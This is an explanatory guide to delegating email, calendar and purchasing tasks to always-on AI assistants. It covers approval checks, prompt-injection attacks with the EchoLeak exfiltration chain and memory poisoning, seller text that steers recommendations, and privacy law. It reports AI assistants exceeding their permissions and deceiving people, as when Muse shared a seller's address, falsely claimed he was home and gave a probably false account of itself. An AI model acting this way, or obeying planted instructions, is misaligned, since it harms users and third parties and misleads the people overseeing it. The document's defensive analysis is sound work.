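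Results for the physiotherapist may well differ from those for coding agents. Much of a coding agent's work stays inside a project where every change can be undone, whereas most of what she wants to delegate reaches another person, and she can't take back an email once a patient has read it. On the other hand, she can judge a two-line email far more easily than most programmers can judge a complicated command.

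OpenAI has tested the check for dots on an assistant's own kind of work. It took records from its employees' dots and edited them so that an action was no longer allowed, for instance by removing the words with which the employee had permitted it. There were 30 cases in each of six categories:

- sharing private information with the wrong people
- deleting or damaging something
- spending money or entering agreements
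- misusing access or weakening security
- sending or publishing something without permission
- acting when it was unclear whether the user had agreed

OpenAI also ran 5,000 unedited requests through the check to see how often it refused ordinary ones. The check generally did well, but slightly worse when the user's permission was ambiguous. Anthropic found the same weakness in a different product, so it probably isn't specific to one classifier. Users can help by writing less ambiguous rules.

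Dots themselves also have trouble with unstated limits. In another test, OpenAI gave them a series of related tasks in which the limits often changed without the user saying so. Dots went beyond what the user intended in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. These were moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, and none was severe. Dots responded correctly in all 17 cases where their permissions changed explicitly during a single task. The physiotherapist should therefore tell her assistant when a permission ends, because it may not work that out from context.

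There seems to be no comparable test of how well people judge requests from a personal assistant, so the rates in the next example are assumptions.

### A week of 200 actions

Suppose the assistant proposes 40 actions a day, of which 30 are routine and 10 are sensitive enough to need careful thought. If 1% of all actions are wrong, a five-day week of 200 actions includes two errors. Assume also that careful review catches 90% of errors, tired review catches 30%, and an automated check catches 80%.

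| Method | Requests she reads in a week | Wrong actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Careful review of everything | 200 | 0.2 |
| Tired review of everything | 200 | 1.4 |
| Automated check on the routine 30, careful review of the other 10 | 50 | 0.35 |
| Automated check on all 40, careful review of the same 10 as well | 50 | 0.31 |

Carefully reviewing every request lets the fewest errors through, but at 30 seconds each it takes an hour and 40 minutes a week, and she is unlikely to stay careful for that long. If she gets tired, seven times as many errors get through. Dividing the work takes her 25 minutes and lets through 0.35 errors a week, or about one every three weeks.

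Dividing the work looks even better once she counts what the errors cost. If a routine mistake costs $20 and a sensitive one $500, the errors that get through cost her an average of $28 a week with careful review of everything, $31 with the work divided, and $196 with tired review. Dividing the work costs only slightly more than careful review because she still reads the requests where a mistake would be expensive.

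Dividing the work only helps if she reads those ten carefully. If she caught 13.6% of the errors in them, as Anthropic's testers did, 0.73 errors a week would get through. Running the automated check on the sensitive actions too would reduce that to 0.39. The extra check makes a big difference only when she isn't careful. These figures assume that she catches the errors the check misses as often as she catches others, but the testers caught them less often.

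Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built before auto mode came out. In it, a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person.

An automated check will also block some actions she wanted. At auto mode's rate of 0.4%, that would happen less than once a week, and a blocked email to a patient can usually wait until she sees it.

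### Whether approval only shifts the blame

A sceptic might say that approval mainly protects the provider, because the user gets many requests she can't properly judge, and when something goes wrong, the provider has a record that she agreed.

*Approval is not oversight*, an opinion piece by the company Unless, argues that people can approve only what they are shown. In its example, an Australian case, an agent got its user the booking they had asked for but did harm in the process, through a flaw that let callers cancel things they didn't own. Asking for approval would not have helped, because the user would have seen the booking they wanted and agreed to it.

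The providers accept part of this. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic calls approval fatigue a serious issue and says that "too many requests teach people to tap through them". Meta's executives told Axios much the same at the launch of Muse. The providers' answer is to ask less often, let lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user has already authorised them, and use a separate system to catch what the user would miss. It is also harder to blame the user when an automated check lets a bad action through, because she never approved it.

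Providers also gain when their assistants ask for approval less often. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. It also advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves, which leaves them with the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

The objection holds for side effects and long chains of steps, where a user sees the goal but not what the assistant does to reach it. It is much less convincing for a single email when the card shows the recipient and the full text, since that is nearly everything the user needs to judge it. Even so, approval is weak evidence that a user understood the request. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

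A better request would describe the consequences as well as the action. If the assistant asks "Move Anna Berg from Thursday to Friday and email her the new time?" instead of "Approve calendar change?", the physiotherapist can notice that it's the wrong Anna. Saying no should also leave everything as it was, so that she never feels pressed to approve something just to keep the practice running.

### The physiotherapist's rules

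She writes her standing rules before she gives the assistant permission to send anything:

- It may search her email and calendar, write drafts and add invoices to her to-do list.
- It may confirm an appointment, after an automated check, if the patient asked for that time and the calendar shows it as free. The reply may contain only the date, the time and the address.
- It must ask before sending any other message, making a payment, or signing or cancelling an agreement.
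- It must never delete email or patient records, or move money between accounts.

The second rule is narrow so that the check has something definite to test. A check like Anthropic's could detect that a reply mentioned a patient's knee and block it. It couldn't verify that the slot was free, because it doesn't have access to what the assistant read in the calendar, so she sets the booking system to refuse double bookings. She also sets the rule to lapse after four weeks unless she renews it.

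Ten approval requests a day would exceed her limit of three interruptions. Most can wait in a list that she goes through at 7:30 a.m. and midday. Only a request about that day's appointments may interrupt her. The assistant has to check the facts again after she approves something, because a slot that was free at 7:30 may be taken by noon.

If she notices that she has approved a whole list without opening a single message, she should shorten the list, because resolving to concentrate harder probably won't work for long. She could write another narrow rule for the most common harmless request, or stop delegating a task that isn't worth the reading it requires.

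## Guarding against hidden instructions

The physiotherapist's standing rules let her assistant confirm appointments by email, so it now reads messages from strangers and sends its own. Anyone who knows the practice's email address can try a prompt injection, which is text placed in an email, page or file so that an assistant reading it treats it as an instruction.

The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stretch of text. Software can label the email as untrusted, but the model may still follow instructions in it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) contrasts this with attacks on databases, which developers can reliably prevent by checking the format of incoming data, whereas ordinary language has no fixed format to check.

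Early attacks were blunt commands, which newer models mostly ignore. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the tricks con artists use on people. A 2025 attack disguised as a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring worked half the time in tests where the user had asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails. Filters that scan incoming text usually miss such messages, because recognising them is about as hard as recognising a lie.

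### Three dangerous ingredients

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem" in a post that Willison (2025) quotes in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Four months earlier, Willison had coined the name "lethal trifecta" for the three things that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant: private data, content written by strangers, and a way to send information out. Removing either the private data or the way to send it out prevents the theft, but an attacker might still do other damage, such as getting the assistant to delete files.

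Of the three, the route by which data leaves is the easiest to overlook. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can contain data, which the site's owner can read in the site's logs. The assistant only has to load the address, perhaps to show an image, and the user may notice nothing. An assistant with read-only access to a mailbox can therefore leak its contents if it can also use a browser.

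Access, memory and initiative each add to the risk. Wider access lets an attacker steal more. Memory can preserve one hostile message for months. An assistant with initiative checks the inbox on its own, so it may read the message at 3 a.m. with nobody watching. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users against broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", but people want an always-on assistant to do roughly that.

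### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak a company's internal data. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

The email's instructions read like an ordinary request to the employee who received it, so Microsoft's injection filter let them through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files and followed the instructions, putting private details in the address of an image in its answer. A second filter should have removed outside links, but it missed the format the researchers used. The employee's app then tried to load the image automatically. The app accepted images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch any address on request, so the details reached the researchers' server.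 The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

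EchoLeak is good evidence that several safeguards can fail in a row when each has a small gap. It doesn't show much about how common real attacks are, although *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for them. Copilot also leaked nothing until the employee asked it something, a step an always-on assistant wouldn't have needed.

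### How often attacks succeed

Leading models now resist most attacks. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, a security guide for its users, describes a 2026 contest in which people made 272,000 attempts to attack agents in 41 scenarios. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. By that strict measure, 0.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old models.

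For newer models, 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* reports OpenAI's own results from October. GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for resisting injections in outside content and GPT-6 Luna 95.80%, which implies that about 3% and 4% of attacks succeeded. The tests differed from those used for Opus 4.5, so the GPT-6 models aren't necessarily weaker. Anthropic's September *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 describes it as the company's most robust model up to then on an outside benchmark. But *FrontierBreach*, a test of workplace tasks by the security company PromptArmor, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, among them Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but that doesn't invalidate the ones it found.

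The most encouraging evidence comes from a public challenge described in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026). Irarrázaval invited anyone to email his OpenClaw assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. If the emails had been independent attempts, this would suggest a success rate below about one in 2,000. They weren't independent, however, because after about 500 emails the assistant noted in its memory that it was probably part of a security exercise, whereas a real attacker would send one email among a hundred ordinary ones. Irarrázaval had also told the assistant not to reply to emails, although it was able to.

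Even a low rate of successful attacks adds up over many users. Suppose a user receives 100 messages a day, one in 10,000 is hostile, and 1% of hostile messages succeed. That makes 36,500 messages a year, of which 3.65 are hostile and 0.0365 succeed. The user has roughly a 31% chance of suffering at least one successful attack in ten years. Ten million users, which is about how many people had set up Muse by October, would suffer 365,000 a year.

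| Share of hostile messages that succeed | Successful attacks per user each year | Among ten million users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 36,500 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 365,000 |
| 4% | 0.15 | 1,460,000 |

The one-in-10,000 figure is only an assumption, and real attacks would come in waves. Someone who finds a wording that works can send it to a million inboxes the same day. But once the provider notices, it can block that wording for everyone, which Willison considers a real advantage of centralised services.

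### Hostile text in memory

An injection that has no immediate effect may still have entered the assistant's memory, where it can look like something the user said. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) used documents and web pages to plant false memories about a user. Assistants stored them up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6.

For the attack to work, the assistant must store the text, later retrieve it and act on it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed this whole process in five memory systems in *MemoryDojo*, using GPT-5.6-Luna. They added one hostile text to something the agent read during its first task, then gave it a series of ordinary tasks. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task. For the second column, another model had refined the text against that memory system. For the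 third, the agent began with about 50 ordinary conversations in memory and worked on a wider mix of tasks.

| Memory system | Plain text | Refined text | Refined text, memory already full of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 45% |
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 31% |

The third column is probably closest to real use, since most people's assistants remember a lot of harmless material that competes with the hostile text. New users, whose assistants remember almost nothing, look more vulnerable. Memory design also matters. Four of the five systems nearly always stored at least part of the hostile text, but Graphiti returned it for only about a third of later tasks because it searches for short facts instead of whole conversations.

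The text also spread. When an agent acted on it, the record of that action could become a second hostile memory, so deleting the original might not be enough. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that attacks in another set of tests succeeded 50% of the time on average, and more often against agents that read and write memory more readily. Existing defences against prompt injection only partly covered these attacks.

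### When a seller steers the assistant

An injection can also bias an assistant's advice without stealing anything. Suppose the physiotherapist asks her assistant to recommend booking software, and one supplier has added text to its product page that tells any visiting assistant to favour that product. The assistant can then argue for the product using information it has about her and the supplier doesn't.

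*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October, with GPT-5 as the assistant and six language models playing the users. Each user had to choose among three products in 144 invented situations. The seller controlled only the text attached to its own product, and couldn't change the product's listed facts or see anything private. The full version of this text instructed the assistant to keep the product in focus, connect it with the user's needs, and offer help with the next steps. The researchers ran the tests in three existing test systems for proactive agents.

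| Test system | Users who chose the seller's product, neutral text | With the steering text |
|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% |

Hidden text steered more users when it had the assistant give personal reasons for choosing a product. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, 44% of simulated users chose the product when the text only told the assistant to focus on it. The share rose to 80% when the text also told the assistant to connect the product with the user's needs, and was 34% when it told the assistant to offer further help instead. Steering was less effective for products that were worse and more expensive, but it still worked on some users.

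Wang and colleagues also tested 25 longer conversations about commitments such as joining an event or taking on unpaid duties. The number of users who fully agreed rose from two (8%) to six (24%). The sample was small, but the assistant was also more likely to keep promoting the seller's goal after a user had objected.

All the users were simulated, so the percentages don't predict how real people would choose. Every product met the user's basic requirements, and GPT-5 is much older than the models behind this autumn's assistants. But the result shows a gap in the protections described so far. An approval request wouldn't help much, because it would show a real product with accurate facts and a reason that fits the user. Blocking outgoing data wouldn't help either, because the seller doesn't need any.

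### What each defence costs

| Defence | What can still go wrong | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist | Attacks unlike those in training | Very little |
| Separating reading from acting | False information in the summary | Lost detail |
| Removing one ingredient | Attacks that don't need it | Sometimes the whole task |
| Keeping passwords from the model | Misuse of accounts already open | Very little |
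| An isolated cloud computer | Leaks from connected accounts | No use of files kept at home |
| Confirming outgoing data | Approval without reading | More interruptions |

Training improves every task at once, but *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may be mostly one attack repeated with small changes.

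OpenClaw suggests separating reading from acting by using a reader agent that has either no tools or read-only ones. The reader summarises untrusted content and passes the summary to the main agent. An attacker whose email takes over the reader then can't use it to send anything. The summary could still contain the hostile instruction, so a form with fixed fields would be safer. If the reader can pass on only a name, a date and a time, the attacker has little room to insert instructions. But the form would also leave out useful details, such as a patient's remark that she can no longer manage the stairs.

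Removing one of the three ingredients is the most reliable way to prevent theft. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside email away from Copilot in some settings, though Copilot then ignores some relevant messages. That would be useless to a practice whose patients all write from outside. Another option is to remove the private data, as in the logged-out mode of OpenAI's Atlas browser, where the agent can research a purchase without access to any of the user's accounts.

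Credential isolation means that the software keeps passwords and tokens outside the text the model sees, and uses them on the model's behalf. A hostile email then can't get the model to reveal a password it has never seen, but may still get it to misuse an account that is already open, because that doesn't require the password.

An isolated cloud computer protects the files on the user's own machine, but an attacker may still be able to reach the accounts connected to the assistant. In the ShadowLeak demonstration, researchers used an email with invisible instructions to make ChatGPT's research agent send out data from a connected Gmail account. The attack worked every time in their controlled tests. The data left directly from OpenAI's cloud, so the user's browser and an employer's monitoring software might not have recorded it.

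OpenAI's check on outgoing data looks for information from the conversation that is about to be sent to somebody else, then blocks it or asks the user. The agent loads a web address automatically only if a separate index has already found that exact address on the public web. A list of trusted sites isn't enough, because a trusted site can forward a request elsewhere, as happened in EchoLeak. If the index doesn't have the address, the agent tries another site or warns the user. Personal links, such as one for rescheduling an appointment, are unlikely to be in a public index, so an assistant that handles many of them could produce enough warnings to cause approval fatigue.

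The action checks described earlier add another barrier, particularly when hidden text can't reach the model that does the checking.

### Better models or structural limits

Stuckey's long-term goal is for people to trust an agent as they would trust their most competent and security-aware colleague. There are reasons to think models can earn that trust. OpenClaw reports that within a model family, the more capable models resisted attacks better, and Irarrázaval became less worried about prompt injection after his challenge. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person, though it adds that using such a model won't always be practical or affordable.

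Willison doubts that this will be enough, because in security "99% is a failing grade". If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a model, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, and OpenClaw cites published success rates above 80% against leading defences once attackers adapt. Willison adds that a colleague who abuses someone's trust faces social consequences, but an AI system can't be held accountable.

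The two sides disagree less about what to do now. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker, who may be honest and well trained but still can't issue refunds above a set limit. It recommends similar limits for AI agents so that a successful attack does less damage.

The case for structural limits is much stronger for data theft, because a thief needs to succeed only once. If the assistant has no way to send data out, even attacks that nobody has thought of yet will fail. Better models matter more for preventing sellers from steering the advice, because a user who wants personal recommendations has to let the assistant combine her private information with what sellers write, and only good judgement can keep the sellers' interests out of the result.

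### The physiotherapist's protections

Her assistant needs her calendar and has to read emails from strangers, since some of them are new patients. She therefore limits how it can send information out. While it handles email, it may not open links or load images, and it may reply only to the patient who wrote. It does web research as a separate task, without access to the mailbox. When a supplier sends an invoice only as a link, she has to open it herself, which takes a few minutes a month.

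She has password-reset emails for her other accounts sent to an address the assistant can't read. She also tells the assistant that no email may add or change a standing instruction. Since it may not follow that rule perfectly, she checks its memory for instructions she doesn't recognise.

When she chooses the booking software, she writes down her requirements and her maximum price before the assistant starts looking. She asks it to list the main drawback of each product, then reads an independent review of the one it recommends before she pays.

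## Protecting other people

The physiotherapist approved all of her assistant's permissions, but most of what it reads is about other people. Few of the patients and suppliers who email the practice know that an AI reads their messages. She can accept a risk to her own privacy but not to a patient's.

Asking everyone first isn't practical, because a new patient may describe her symptoms in her first email. The physiotherapist therefore needs a way to decide what the assistant may do with other people's information when she can't ask them.

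### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that people share information in a particular setting, such as a clinic or a family, and that each setting has norms about where the information may go next. In her view, passing information on violates privacy when it breaks those norms, even if the information was never secret. Judging whether it does requires knowing whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it is passed on.

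Suppose a patient, Anna, emails her physiotherapist to say that her multiple sclerosis has flared up and she needs a longer appointment. The physiotherapist gives her Tom's 10 a.m. slot and moves Tom to 11:30. When Tom asks why, the physiotherapist's AI assistant drafts a friendly reply explaining that Anna's illness has got worse. Sending that reply would be a serious breach of Anna's confidence, even though it is accurate, no attacker is involved, and the assistant had permission to read both emails.

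| Recipient | Information | Terms | Fits the norms of a clinic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physiotherapist | Anna's flare-up | In confidence, for her treatment | Yes |
| The colleague who treats Anna next week | Anna's flare-up | In confidence, for her treatment | Yes |
| Tom | Anna's flare-up | To explain a change | No |
| Tom | The practice had to move his appointment | To explain a change | Yes |

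Leaving out Anna's name might not be enough, because Tom may see who comes out of the treatment room before him. The physiotherapist's rules would require the assistant to ask her before sending this reply, but she could easily approve it if she only checked the new time. Her approval also wouldn't count as Anna's consent.

The theory is less helpful where the norms are unclear. Doctors have long been expected to keep patients' secrets, but nobody has settled whether an assistant may note that a friend of its user is getting divorced. Norms can also be bad or out of date. Nissenbaum therefore treats a break with existing norms as a warning, and asks whether the new flow of information serves the purpose of the setting better than the old one. An assistant might well pass that test if it told the colleague about Anna's recent fall before the colleague treated her.

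### The keyboard sale

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that he did it as an experiment.

Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises a Guardian report based on accounts from both the seller, Robb, and the buyer, Usman. On Saturday 26 September Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available, and Muse immediately replied that it was. Muse agreed on a price with him and sent him Robb's address. Several hours later Usman arrived at the building with his wife and daughter and wrote to say he was there. Muse answered "yep I'm here!", although Robb was out and knew nothing about the visit. The family waited for 20 minutes and left. An hour later Muse sent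 an apology, in Robb's name, for having been "tied up".

Usman thought he was talking to Robb the whole time. Robb's own first message reached him 24 hours later.

When Robb set up the sale, he entered his address as the pickup location. Muse then offered him two options for Marketplace messages, "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always", and he chose the second. He says he expected Muse to ask him again before accepting an offer.

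David Singleton of Meta responded that in similar reports the company had consistently found that Muse followed instructions and correctly asked for permission. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) pointed out at the time that this didn't establish what had happened to Robb. Singleton later said that Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls", according to *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026). Robb said he learned from going through the activity with Meta that his permission had covered a reply template containing the address, and that Meta planned to make the prompt clearer.

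Whether Robb had authorised the visit depends on which step one asks about.

| What Muse did | What could count as permission | What Robb says |
|---|---|---|
| Said the keyboard was available | "Allow Always" | He wanted this |
| Sent the address | "Allow Always", plus the address in the pickup field | He never agreed to share it with buyers |
| Accepted a low price | His request to handle the sale | He expected to approve offers |
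| Arranged a visit | His request to handle the sale | He expected to approve this too |
| Said he was at home | Nothing | He didn't know about the message |

Meta may be right that its controls worked as designed. Those controls gave permission for a type of message, and that permission extended to the address and the visit. Muse told Robb that it had wrongly treated the pickup location and the automatic replies as permission to share the address. That reasonably describes the problem, but it is weak evidence of what happened inside the system, because Muse also gave the columnist Jason Aten a confident explanation that was probably false.

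Contextual integrity explains why Robb felt wronged even though he had typed in the address himself. Sellers on Marketplace give buyers their addresses, but they normally choose the buyer and the time first. Muse sent the right kind of information to a plausible recipient, but Robb had not chosen the buyer or the time.

The last row of the table shows a different kind of failure. Robb lost some privacy, but Muse told Usman something untrue, and he wasted an evening as a result. Robb's permission could not have made that acceptable.

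Robb then told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test whether it still did. He told the Guardian that it gave the address to five people. Muse may still have been using the template, in which case he needed to change the permission or remove the address. *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* (Arntz, 2026) recommends using a public meeting place for sales. A seller who does this can withhold their home address from the assistant, which then can't reveal it.

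### Tests of discretion

*PrivacyLens* (Yijia Shao and colleagues, 2024) measured how often assistants disclose things in the wrong setting, which Robb's case can't show. The researchers turned each of 493 privacy norms into a short story and then into a simulated record of an agent at work, and had a language model take the final step, such as sending an email. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models did much better when asked whether sharing the information would be acceptable. An assistant that answers questions about confidentiality well may therefore still disclose confidential information in an email.

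*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested how models use information already in an assistant's memory. Each invented user had more than 100 personal details stored, on matters such as health and money, and the models wrote messages for a range of tasks. A detail that was essential for one task was inappropriate for another, so a model couldn't pass by always keeping certain topics secret. For example, a diagnosis might belong in a letter to an insurer but not in one to a landlord.

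The worst model disclosed 69% of the details inappropriately. GPT-5 did far better, but its leaks accumulated as it did more work:

| How much GPT-5 was used | Details disclosed where they didn't belong |
|---|---|
| One task | 0.1% |
| 40 tasks | 9.6% |
| 40 tasks, five attempts at each | 25.1% |

For someone with 100 details on file, the second row means that about ten reached somebody who shouldn't have seen them. The third row shows that the model leaked different details when given exactly the same request again, so a user who tries one awkward email and gets a discreet answer has learned very little about what the assistant might leak next time.

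Telling models to respect privacy didn't solve the problem. They tended to share either everything or nothing, and those with fewer violations often left out details that the task needed. Newer models may well violate privacy less often than GPT-5, but an always-on assistant writes far more than 40 messages, so even a much lower rate would matter.

A more reliable approach is to decide what the assistant may see before it starts writing. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2024), from a team at Google, uses one model to select the minimum data for a task and a second model, which sees only that selection, to communicate with outside parties. When the other party invented a situation to make disclosure seem appropriate, an ordinary agent's rate of protecting the user's data fell from 94% to 45%, while the two-model system's rate was 97%.

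Tom's email could work the same way. If the assistant writes rescheduling messages using only Tom's name and the old and new times, it can't mention Anna. But useful details can get lost, as with the separate reader agent that OpenClaw suggests.

### Duet's check on outgoing messages

Anthropic says Duet uses a dedicated classifier, together with a safety prompt, to check each message for leaks of sensitive information. Pogorelec reports that the check also covers files Duet uploads through its browser.

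It divides sensitive information into two tiers. Duet must never share anything in the stricter tier, even if the user asks. This tier includes passwords and other credentials, full payment card and bank account numbers, and government identification numbers. The second tier covers other private information, such as health and financial details, which Duet can share only with explicit consent. If the check blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and resubmit the message for approval.

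The stricter tier is easy to enforce because card numbers look much the same in any setting, but it will sometimes be inconvenient. If an insurer needs the practice's bank account number to make a payment, the physiotherapist has to send the number herself.

The second tier doesn't fully protect other people, because a user's instruction to send private information can count as consent. If the user told Duet to explain to Tom why his appointment had moved, and to mention that another patient was ill, the check might reasonably conclude that she had agreed to share the information, even though Anna, the ill patient, hadn't. A check could in principle identify whom the information is about and treat the user's instruction as consent only for information about herself, but it would then block many harmless messages, such as one telling a grandmother that her grandson has a cold.

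Anthropic acknowledges that the check may miss sensitive information and flag harmless messages during the research preview. It hasn't given rates for either error, so users can't tell how much to rely on the check.

### People who never signed up

An assistant can also build up a picture of someone without sending anything to anyone. Sataua notes that assistants work better the more they know about their users, and perhaps about their users' friends, family and colleagues. An assistant that helps a user choose a birthday present for their sister may remember her clothes size, her new job and her pregnancy.

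Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that the 3.9 billion people who use Meta's services could feed Muse's memory of friends and contacts, and that they can't opt out. That number is an upper limit on who might be affected, since only about 10 million people had set up Muse by late October. But avoiding Muse offers limited protection, because a person's contacts may use it. The United States and Canada have roughly 300 million adults, so about one in 30 had set it up. If someone there regularly writes to 30 people, and each independently has a one-in-30 chance of using Muse, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. The real figure depends on how users cluster among friends and whether they have let Muse read their messages.

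Non-users also have few ways to correct what an assistant has stored about them. A user can at least open the memory settings, but her sister doesn't know which assistants have stored information about her. If the sister asked a provider, it would have to search the memories of millions of accounts for a person with a common name, and a full answer could expose what its users had written in private.

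The user is usually better placed to help. The physiotherapist can search her assistant's memory for Anna's name, show Anna any entries about her and delete them. She has a rule against the assistant remembering anything about individual patients, so she should find nothing. Searching for a few patients' names is a quick way to check that the assistant follows the rule.

### Whether the assistant must say it is an AI

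If Usman had known he was writing to an AI, he might have waited for Robb to confirm before bringing his family across Toronto. Muse was "almost imitating me", said Robb, who had expected its messages to carry a label because Meta owns Muse, Marketplace and Messenger. The Guardian noted that another Meta product, Meta AI, makes it obvious that people are talking to a chatbot.

The law is patchy. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule seems to cover an assistant that negotiates by itself, but it is less clear whether it covers one that drafts an email for its user to approve. A narrower California law, in force since 2019, forbids deceiving someone about a bot's artificial identity in order to encourage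 a sale. A seller in Robb's position would probably not have broken it, because he didn't intend to deceive anybody.

A sensible rule is to label an assistant's message only if no person read it before it was sent. The recipient should know this because she may want to double-check an important detail or avoid mentioning something private. The label should also include a way to reach a person, or she can't do much with the information. There are reasonable objections to labelling every message. People already use software to correct or translate their emails without saying so, a user who has read and approved a reply has taken responsibility for it, and a notice on every message would soon go unread.

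### When data protection law applies

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, data protection law exempts individuals who handle information for purely personal or household purposes. Someone whose assistant remembers her father's hospital visits doesn't have to write him a privacy notice. The EU's Court of Justice has set out two limits to this exemption. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had described her colleagues on a public website and mentioned that one had injured her foot. The court held that the exemption didn't cover publishing information to an unlimited number of people. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held that the exemption didn't cover a man's home security camera because the camera also filmed the street.

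| What the assistant does | Does the household exemption probably apply? |
|---|---|
| Reminds its user about her father's hospital visit | Yes |
| Sells her old keyboard | Yes, unless she trades regularly |
| Posts pictures of her child's football team on a public page | No |
| Confirms patients' appointments | No |

The household exemption protects only the user. According to the EU regulation's preamble, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, even when their customers are private individuals.

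For the practice, the physiotherapist is the controller, the legal term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Using health data requires a specific legal basis. The provider is her processor if it handles the data only on her instructions, but it becomes a controller too if it uses the data for its own purposes, such as improving its models. The law requires a contract between a controller and a processor, so she should check whether her plan includes one, because consumer plans often don't. In the United States, medical practices covered by the health privacy law HIPAA need a similar agreement before an outside company handles their patient information. A larger practice would have further duties as an employer.

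Initiative makes these roles harder to assign. If the assistant searches old emails unprompted for patients who might want an earlier slot, the physiotherapist never chose that use of their data. But she can't make the software responsible, because only people and organisations can be controllers. *Tech Futures: Agentic AI*, a January 2026 report by the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop or use. It also warns that it can be hard to tell who controls the data when several companies supply parts of an agent, that people may define an agent's purposes too broadly, and that personal assistants concentrate a lot of information in one place.

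Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November, ahead of the rest of Europe, and the regulator issued advice the same day, according to KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* (2026). Always-on assistants are attractive because they can serve a broad purpose like "help run my practice", so the regulator's concern about purposes will be hard to satisfy. Narrow standing rules help because each one states what the assistant may use the data for.

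### When everyone has an assistant

An assistant can respect everyone's privacy and still leave other people worse off by serving its own user too well. Paliskara and colleagues simulated four settings in which people shared a resource (*Worse Together*, November 2026). The group did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

For example, suppose the practice has 12 free slots next week and ten patients who need one each. If every patient's assistant reserves two slots while its user decides, the first six patients take all 12 and the other four get none. The six assistants that booked early have each done their job well. A single assistant working for all ten patients would book one slot for each and leave two free.

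That is a weak argument for giving everyone the same assistant. It would have to know all ten patients' reasons for wanting an appointment, and someone would have to decide whose need came first. The results also come from simulations, and real patients might behave better or worse than the simulated users. It would be easier for whoever runs the shared resource to set limits that apply to every assistant. The physiotherapist sets her booking system to hold only one slot per patient and to release it if the patient doesn't confirm within two hours.

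### The physiotherapist's rules for other people's information

She then adds four rules to protect her patients and anyone else who writes to the practice:

- A message to one patient may not mention another, even without a name. If somebody asks why an appointment moved, the answer is that the practice had to change its schedule.
- The assistant writes rescheduling messages from the recipient's name and the appointment times alone.
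- Any message that goes out without her reading it ends with a line stating that the practice's AI assistant wrote it, and giving the phone number.
- The assistant may not claim that she is somewhere, has done something or has read a message unless she has told it so.

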